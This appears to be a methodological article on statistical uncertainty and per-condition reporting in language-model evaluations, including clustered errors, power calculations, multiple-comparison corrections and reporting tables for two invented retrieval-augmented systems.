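All these formulas count each question as separate evidence. Fasolino's model gave no correct answers in 147 runs with irrelevant passages. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its accuracy at about 2%. But the runs came from 49 question slots, each used three times. Counting slots instead of runs raises the limit to about 6%. Twelve of the slots repeat earlier questions, so counting only the 37 distinct questions raises it to about 8%.

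The lower count is safer because the repeats added almost no information. When Fasolino ran 147 pairs of identical prompts, the two responses had the same wording in 88.4% of pairs, and only one pair differed in correctness. Even with the lower count, the drop from 83.7% to zero is far too large for chance to explain.

The same study's six-point gap between no passage (83.7%, or 41 of 49 slots) and retrieved passages (77.6%, or 38 of 49) is much less certain. Fasolino reports that the model lost eight questions when given retrieved passages. If those are eight slots, it must have gained five others, and McNemar's test on 8 losses and 5 gains gives a p-value of 0.58. The study therefore doesn't establish that retrieval lowered accuracy overall.

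Fasolino correctly computes intervals by resampling the 37 distinct questions. The 72% loss of correct answers with three altered passages has an interval from 51.5% to 92.0%. Fasolino also withdrew an earlier ranking of how harmful swapped names, swapped numbers and negations were, partly because the interval for the difference between each pair included zero.

Questions can be related without being identical. In SQuAD, several questions share one passage, so a confusing passage can cause several errors at once. To account for this, Miller uses a clustered standard error:

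$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall mean. The added term is positive when answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered standard error was 1.34. For a paired comparison, researchers apply the same correction to the differences.

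A rough version of this correction is the design effect. If each group has $m$ results, and $\rho$ measures how alike they are on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, $n$ results are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose researchers test 1,000 questions with five irrelevant passages each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 5,000 results are worth about 1,667. The simplest safe analysis averages the five results for each question and then treats the 1,000 averages as the data. Extra passages make each average more reliable, but they don't add questions.

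Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the uncertainty of a score, using school maths problems that other researchers had generated from templates. The score's standard deviation over repeated draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both designs, so they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% with ten. Resampling whole templates raised the 51% only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Researchers who make many altered versions of a few passages would face the same problem.

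### Asking each question more than once

Repeats are more useful when a model's answers vary. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. If $x$ is a question's probability of a right answer, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer around it, and the model answers each question $K$ times, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

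Repeats reduce only the second part of the variance. If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions requires as many answers as asking each question twice, but it cuts the variance by half, so new questions are better if they are available. However, altered passages take work to make, so repeats may be easier.

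Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make answers vary less, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. In a true-or-false test with evenly spread probabilities, the model would then always get a given question right or always get it wrong. The variance of a single-answer score would stay the same, but asking each question repeatedly could no longer reduce it. Some sources of variation would also remain, as *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the evaluation procedure among the causes.

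### Many comparisons at once

Reporting conditions and groups separately creates many chances for a false alarm. Comparing five models with their earlier versions, under four conditions and on two groups of questions, takes 40 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, about two would look significant even if nothing had changed. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

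The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 would need a p-value below 0.00125. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies Holm's method to a set of 40 paired comparisons.

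Very small groups may be unable to reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons, however large the difference. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human judges in 48 groups of at most eight recordings. Seven groups showed a significant difference when the researchers treated the judges' results as independent, but only two did under an exact paired test. In both, one judge caught all eight problems and the other caught none. That split gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight recordings, but a Bonferroni correction for 48 comparisons would require 0.001. The researchers sensibly call their significant results hypotheses to confirm.

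The same caution applies to the 17 questions with irrelevant evidence in the DRUID dataset from *CUB*. Suppressing one model's parametric knowledge reduced its correct answers from 12 to 3. The exact p-value is between 0.004 and 0.035, depending on how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. That is below the usual 0.05 threshold for a single planned comparison, but correcting for the up to 63 combinations of model and technique in *CUB* would lower the threshold to 0.0008. Better evidence for the effect is that the technique consistently lowered scores with irrelevant passages elsewhere in the benchmark.

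Correcting for multiple comparisons matters less when a large test shows a large drop in score. The 71.65-point gap between the T5 models would remain statistically significant after a correction for millions of comparisons. Small differences can lose significance, and researchers can reduce that risk by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results.

### How many questions a test needs

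A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. To detect a difference $\delta$ at a threshold of 0.05 with 80% power, Miller's formula requires

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}.$$

$\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference across questions, and the other two terms are the randomness in each set of answers. With one right-or-wrong answer per question in each condition, the numerator is roughly $d$, the share of questions that flip between right and wrong, so $n \approx 7.85\,d/\delta^2$. The table uses this approximation. The bottom row assumes different questions in each condition and a starting accuracy of 70%.

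| Share of questions that flip | To detect a 5-point fall | To detect a 20-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 314 | Not possible |
| 20% | 628 | 40 |
| 30% | 942 | 59 |
| 40% | 1,256 | 79 |
| Different questions | 1,374 per condition | 91 per condition |

A few dozen questions can be enough to detect a 20-point fall in accuracy, but detecting a 5-point fall takes hundreds. A 20-point fall is possible only if at least 20% of answers change between right and wrong. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example in which 969 questions can detect a 3-point difference.

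These requirements apply to each group that a report compares. For one of the T5 models that Shaier and colleagues tested, known questions made up 16.9% of the total. If 20% of the model's answers to known questions flipped, detecting a 5-point fall among them would take 628 known questions, or about 3,700 questions in total. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has only about 26 test items per language. At its stricter threshold of 0.01, the gap between two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would have to be 34 points to be detectable, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

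Official guidance is starting to cover the uncertainty in these comparisons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends balancing statistical power against cost when choosing how many items to test, but it does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft, has a section on analysing and reporting results.

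A test with too few questions can also make a model look robust. Suppose researchers add irrelevant passages to 100 questions, and the model loses 12 right answers and gains 8. The p-value is 0.50, so they might report no significant drop, but the change is −4 ± 8.7 points, an interval from about a 13-point drop to a 5-point gain.

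## What a per-condition report should show

Suppose a company has to choose between two systems, A and B. Researchers put the same 500 questions to both systems in each of the four conditions, and both average 74.0%. (The systems and all their results are invented.)

| System | None | Relevant | Irrelevant | Altered | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 (60.0%) | 460 (92.0%) | 290 (58.0%) | 430 (86.0%) | 74.0% |
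| B | 325 (65.0%) | 480 (96.0%) | 195 (39.0%) | 480 (96.0%) | 74.0% |

B does better than A in three conditions and 19 points worse in the fourth. A company whose search often returns the wrong page needs to know this and can't learn it from the average. Even the eight scores don't show what counted as correct, whether the failures were refusals or wrong answers, or how many individual answers changed.

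### From eight scores to a full table

The report should first add the answer key for each condition. In this test, the key is the true answer in the first three conditions and the passage's answer in the altered one. B scored 96% on altered passages because it repeated the false answer for 480 of the 500 questions. Without the key, a reader could take that score to mean that B resists false text. If the key were the true answer, B would score at most 4% on those passages.

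Abstentions need their own column. With irrelevant passages, B fails on about 1.5 times as many questions as A (305 versus 210), but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers (270 versus 70), because A abstained on 140 of the questions it failed and B on only 35.

A report should state which condition each change in score is measured from. For the relevant and irrelevant conditions, this can be the score with no context. For altered passages, the relevant condition is better, because the two passages differ only in the edit. A scores 26 points higher on altered passages than with no context, but this difference isn't very useful because it compares copying a false answer with knowing a true one.

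The last columns count right answers lost and gained. When researchers add irrelevant passages, A loses 20, or 7% of the answers it got right unaided, and gains 10. B loses 150, or 46%, and gains 20.

The finished table has Wilson intervals for the scores and paired intervals for the changes.

| System and context | Correct answer | Questions | Score (95% interval) | Abstained | Wrong | Change in points | Lost | Gained |
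|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | True | 500 | 60.0% (55.6–64.2) | 120 | 80 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| A, relevant | True | 500 | 92.0% (89.3–94.1) | 12 | 28 | +32.0 ± 4.3 from none | 6 | 166 |
| A, irrelevant | True | 500 | 58.0% (53.6–62.2) | 140 | 70 | −2.0 ± 2.1 from none | 20 | 10 |
| A, altered | Passage's | 500 | 86.0% (82.7–88.8) | 10 | 60 | −6.0 ± 3.0 from relevant | 45 | 15 |
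| B, none | True | 500 | 65.0% (60.7–69.1) | 25 | 150 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| B, relevant | True | 500 | 96.0% (93.9–97.4) | 2 | 18 | +31.0 ± 4.2 from none | 5 | 160 |
| B, irrelevant | True | 500 | 39.0% (34.8–43.3) | 35 | 270 | −26.0 ± 4.6 from none | 150 | 20 |
| B, altered | Passage's | 500 | 96.0% (93.9–97.4) | 2 | 18 | 0.0 ± 1.9 from relevant | 12 | 12 |

Irrelevant passages may not have lowered A's overall score, since the interval for its change just includes zero. B's score fell by somewhere between 21 and 31 points.

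For the altered rows, the report could also count the wrong answers that repeat the original answer. If 48 of A's 60 wrong answers repeat it, A's errors come mostly from what it memorised. If only five do, A is probably misreading the passages, which is a different problem for the developer to fix.

### Cells without a result

Suppose nobody had tested B with irrelevant passages. If the report leaves that cell blank, a spreadsheet will average the other three scores and give B 85.7%, well ahead of A's 74.0%, only because B's worst result is missing. If the software treats the blank as zero, B gets 64.3%, which is also wrong. The report should mark the cell "not measured" and give no four-condition average for B. It could still compare the two systems on the three conditions they share, where B leads by 85.7% to 79.3%, as long as it names the missing condition.

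A table should have a separate mark for "not applicable", as the one above does, for cells that would compare a condition with itself. A zero should appear only where researchers ran the test and the system got nothing right. If a run crashed or the software couldn't read some responses, the question count should show how many are missing, for example as "488 of 500", and a note should give the reason. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the missing twelve were the hard questions.

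### What to state about prompts and passages

Some information doesn't fit in a table of scores but can change what the scores mean. A report should state:

- the exact prompt in each condition, with any worked examples and any instruction about whether to rely on the passage
- the version of the model, its settings and the number of attempts at each question
- where the relevant passages came from, how researchers altered them, and whether the irrelevant ones were random or on the same topic
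- who checked the passages, how many they checked and how many they found in the wrong condition
- the scoring rule, the phrases it accepts as abstentions, and the name of any language model used as a grader, with its rate of agreement with people
- how many questions researchers removed, and why
- which comparisons they planned before seeing the results.

One sample item per condition, printed in full, often explains more than a paragraph of description. Havaldar and Santus's paper on public companies describes its false passages in two incompatible ways, and one complete example would have shown which was right. They put their dataset online, so readers can at least look for the answer there.

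*FaithEval* is a good model for several of these items. Ming and colleagues print the instruction for each task, list the phrases they accept, and describe how they checked each kind of passage. For passages with the answer removed, human annotators agreed more than 98% of the time. For documents that contradict each other, three paid workers judged each item and the majority decided. For the altered science passages, the last check was weaker, confirming only that every word of the false answer appeared in the text. Readers who know how the checks differ can trust the three scores to different degrees.

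Researchers also have to decide whether every system should get the same prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using identical scoring, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. It asks evaluators who adjust a prompt between runs to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. For A and B, this record could matter more than any other note, because a better prompt alone prevented one model's collapse in *CUB*. If A's developers tried twelve prompts and B's tried one, B's 39% might be due to a poor prompt.

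### A chart for readers who skip the table

Many readers won't study a table with nine columns, so a report can show the eight scores in a chart on the first page and put the full table later. In the *Science* policy article *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) suggest putting detailed breakdowns in supplementary materials or online when space is short.

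A dot plot works well for this. Each condition gets a row with a dot for A and a dot for B on a scale from 0 to 100, and a line through each dot shows its interval. Readers can easily see that B's dot is to the right of A's in three rows and far to the left in the irrelevant row. A second panel can show losses as bars to the left of zero and gains as bars to the right. B's bar of 150 losses would be over seven times as long as A's.

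Stacked bars are less suitable. If each system has one bar made of four coloured segments, A's and B's bars are the same length, so the systems look equal at first. Only the first segments share a baseline, so the others are hard to compare.

*Not a Number* (2022), an earlier paper by Burnell and others, introduces "agent characteristic grids", which plot success against features that should make a task steadily easier or harder. In a competition for agents in a simulated animal-testing environment, the grids showed that agents with the same average could succeed and fail in very different parts of the grid. The four context conditions have no natural order from easy to hard, so a grid would better suit a feature like the length of an irrelevant passage.

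### One number for a ranking

A chart still doesn't say which system comes first, and a leaderboard or a purchasing decision needs an order. Burnell and colleagues accept that a single figure is useful for comparing systems at a glance. However, an equal-weight average is only one of the figures that could be used for this. If $s_k$ is the score in condition $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $x_{ik}$ is 1 when a system gets question $i$ right in condition $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, four alternatives are:

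| Summary | Formula | A | B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst condition | $\min_k s_k$ | 58.0 | 39.0 | Penalises a lack of knowledge as well as a collapse |
| Largest gap | $\max_k s_k - \min_k s_k$ | 34.0 | 57.0 | Rewards a system that is equally bad everywhere |
| Right in every condition | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_k x_{ik}$ | 50.0 | 33.0 | Falls as researchers add conditions |
| Average with stated weights | $\sum_k w_k s_k$ | Varies | Varies | Depends on weights that may be guesses |

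A does better on all of the first three (a small gap is better), so they separate systems with the same equal-weight average, but each can mislead.

Ranking by worst-condition score would put B, at 39%, above a small model that scores 30% with no passage and gives the same answers when an irrelevant passage is added. A's worst score of 58% is also mostly explained by its score with no passage, which is only 60%. A report should therefore show the worst score next to the change from the no-context condition. The worst score also tends to be too low when the test is small. If a system's true score is 70% in all four conditions and each condition has its own set of 100 questions, the lowest of the four measured scores will average about 65%.

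The largest gap between conditions penalizes a system for benefiting from relevant passages, which is why A's gap is 34 points. A system that scored 40% in every condition would have a perfect gap of zero. A gap is more informative between two conditions where a good system should score the same. Under this key, those are no context and irrelevant context, where the gap is 2 points for A and 26 for B.

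The share of questions that a system gets right in every condition is the strictest of the four summaries. It suits a user who can't control what the search returns and needs the same question to get a correct answer every time. It can't exceed the worst condition's score, and ordinary randomness lowers it. For example, a system with an independent 90% chance of being right in each of four conditions would be right in all four only 66% of the time. Readers can't calculate this share from the condition scores. System A's four scores allow any share from 0% to 58%, and System B's allow any from 0% to 39%.

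### Worst-group accuracy

The worst-condition score is a version of a measure that machine-learning researchers call worst-group accuracy. They divide the test examples into groups, calculate accuracy in each and report the lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} x_i,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $x_i$ is 1 for a correct answer. Some training methods use the same idea and try to reduce the error of the worst group instead of the average error.

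Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have sharply raised its overall accuracy without any change in the system.

The measure can only reveal failures in groups that researchers think to define. Another system that Burnell and colleagues describe seemed to recognise ships and horses in photographs very well, but it was relying on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. Grouping the pictures by type of object would probably not have exposed this, but grouping them by whether they had a watermark would have. In question answering, accuracy can look acceptable in the worst of four context conditions even when it is much lower for known questions with altered passages.

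The Worst-tail Degradation of Zhang and colleagues doesn't require defining groups, because it picks out the questions that lost the most. But it doesn't show what those questions have in common, so a developer can't use it to predict which questions will fail next.

### When nobody knows the weights

A weighted average can favour either system, depending on the weights. With weights of 10% for no context, 40% for relevant, 40% for irrelevant and 10% for altered passages, A scores 74.6 and B scores 70.1. With weights of 5%, 80%, 10% and 5%, A scores 86.7 and B scores 88.75. The first set fits a company whose search fails as often as it succeeds, and the second fits a company whose search usually works.

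Companies often don't know the right weights, especially before a product has users. But they may not need exact values to choose between two systems. Suppose no context and altered passages each get 5%, and the rest is split between relevant and irrelevant passages. If $w$ is the weight of irrelevant passages, A leads when

$$19w > 0.05 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 10 + 4(0.90 - w),$$

which means when $w$ is above about 19%. The company then only has to find out whether its search returns irrelevant pages more or less often than that. It could have someone label 200 logged searches. If 30% turn out to be irrelevant, the interval is roughly 24% to 36%, and A is the better choice even at the lower end. If 20% are irrelevant, the sample can't settle the matter, and the two systems would score about the same anyway.

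The weight of altered passages is harder to estimate, because the person labelling the searches has to know when a plausible document is false or out of date. A report can show results for several weights instead of one. If it also prints the score for each condition, readers with better information can apply their own weights.

Equal weighting is also a choice, and researchers often make it without examining it. Burnell and colleagues point to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, where a simple average gives a task on understanding sports as much influence as one on causal reasoning. They ask researchers to explain their choice of weights.

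A report can keep a single figure without losing the detail by letting readers see the results behind it. In its report on the pilot of ARIA, an evaluation programme for AI systems, NIST (2025) combines different measurements in what it calls measurement trees. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes the tree as a structure that lets evaluators zoom in from the combined results. For A and B, the top of the tree would show 74.0 for both, and the next level down would include 58 and 39. This only helps readers who look at that level, so the score for the worst condition should probably appear next to the top figure.

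### Publishing the result for every question

B leads A by 5 points with no context, but readers can't test whether that lead is due to chance, even with the full table. The test requires the number of questions that only one of the systems got right, which the table doesn't include.

A per-condition report should include a file with one row per question, listing the question's identifier, its condition, and each system's response and its mark. Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to release all such results, along with the labels of each test item, so that others can run analyses the original paper left out. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

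They also give a medical example, in which an AI system did better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer. But it missed some cancers that all six had found, and the researchers couldn't easily explain why. The overall scores would support replacing the radiologists, while the case-by-case results suggest that people and the system should check each other.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reporting requires someone to label the features of each test item, and that differences between small groups of items can arise by chance. They recommend using larger and more varied tests, correcting for multiple comparisons, and choosing the important features in advance. Labelling context conditions takes much less work than labelling most features, because researchers who build an altered passage already know that it is altered. Burnell and colleagues add that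 many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first, a fear that more funding for labelling wouldn't remove.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends keeping part of each dataset private because published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Researchers could still publish the mark for each private question under an anonymous identifier. Readers could then count flips and run paired tests without seeing the questions, though they couldn't check the passages or the grading.

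### More columns, more figures to quote

A vendor can quote per-condition results selectively, which isn't possible when a paper reports only an average. B's developer could truthfully advertise that B "beats A in three of four conditions" or "scores 96% with conflicting evidence".

However, an average doesn't prevent selective reporting. The developer can leave the irrelevant-context condition out of the test and publish B's 85.7%, and readers couldn't tell from that number that anything was missing. If the full table is public, a competitor or journalist can quickly find the 39%.

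Researchers can also limit selective quotation through pre-registration, which means recording before a study how they will run it and what they will report. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends both this and broken-down results. For A and B, researchers might state beforehand that the main result is the change from no context to irrelevant context, and that the summary will always give all four scores. A marketing department can still quote whatever it likes, but readers can compare the quotation with the plan.

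### What guidance and published tests include

Few published papers have broken down their results. In a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) found that 13 of 66 papers reported separate results for subgroups and 15 included an error analysis.

Reports often omit more basic information too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover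 all kinds of tests, but they suggest that a reader who finds a score of 39% often couldn't work out why someone else got 60%.

Reuel and colleagues propose storing each score with a path that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a subset and scoring rule. For example, GPT-5 is claimed to score 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the path shows that this figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version. A context condition could be stored as a subset in the same way, so B's 39% would always carry the label "irrelevant context". The website also has separate views for researchers and policy readers, which is another answer to the complaint that nobody reads long tables.

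Official guidance from 2026 supports parts of the table but does not call for all of it. The International Network asks evaluators to identify the components of what they measure and to measure each separately. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These standards are broad enough that a developer could plausibly claim to meet them with a single average.

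ISED's minimum list covers the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and conflicts of interest, but not a breakdown by type of input. ISED does ask for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations, and gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%. It then suggests that there might be no statistical reason to prefer a model that gets 87 right, because the intervals overlap, but this is too cautious if both models answered the same 100 questions.

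Draft US guidance from NIST, open for comment until 31 March 2026, advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites both points and calls for the guidance to go further by including worst-case outcomes, the variation between repeated runs, and the severity of failures. A severity column would improve the table for A and B, because B's 270 wrong answers could be harmless slips about founding years or wrong doses of a medicine.

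Recent tests of context use already include many of the table's columns. In *CUB*, Hagström and colleagues give a score for each type of context and its share of the test set, and Havaldar and Santus report the losses. Zhang and colleagues print the average change next to the worst losses and also sort GPT-5.4's new errors by cause. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of these errors were calculation mistakes, which gives a developer a much better idea of what to fix than the model's 2.1-point drop in accuracy.
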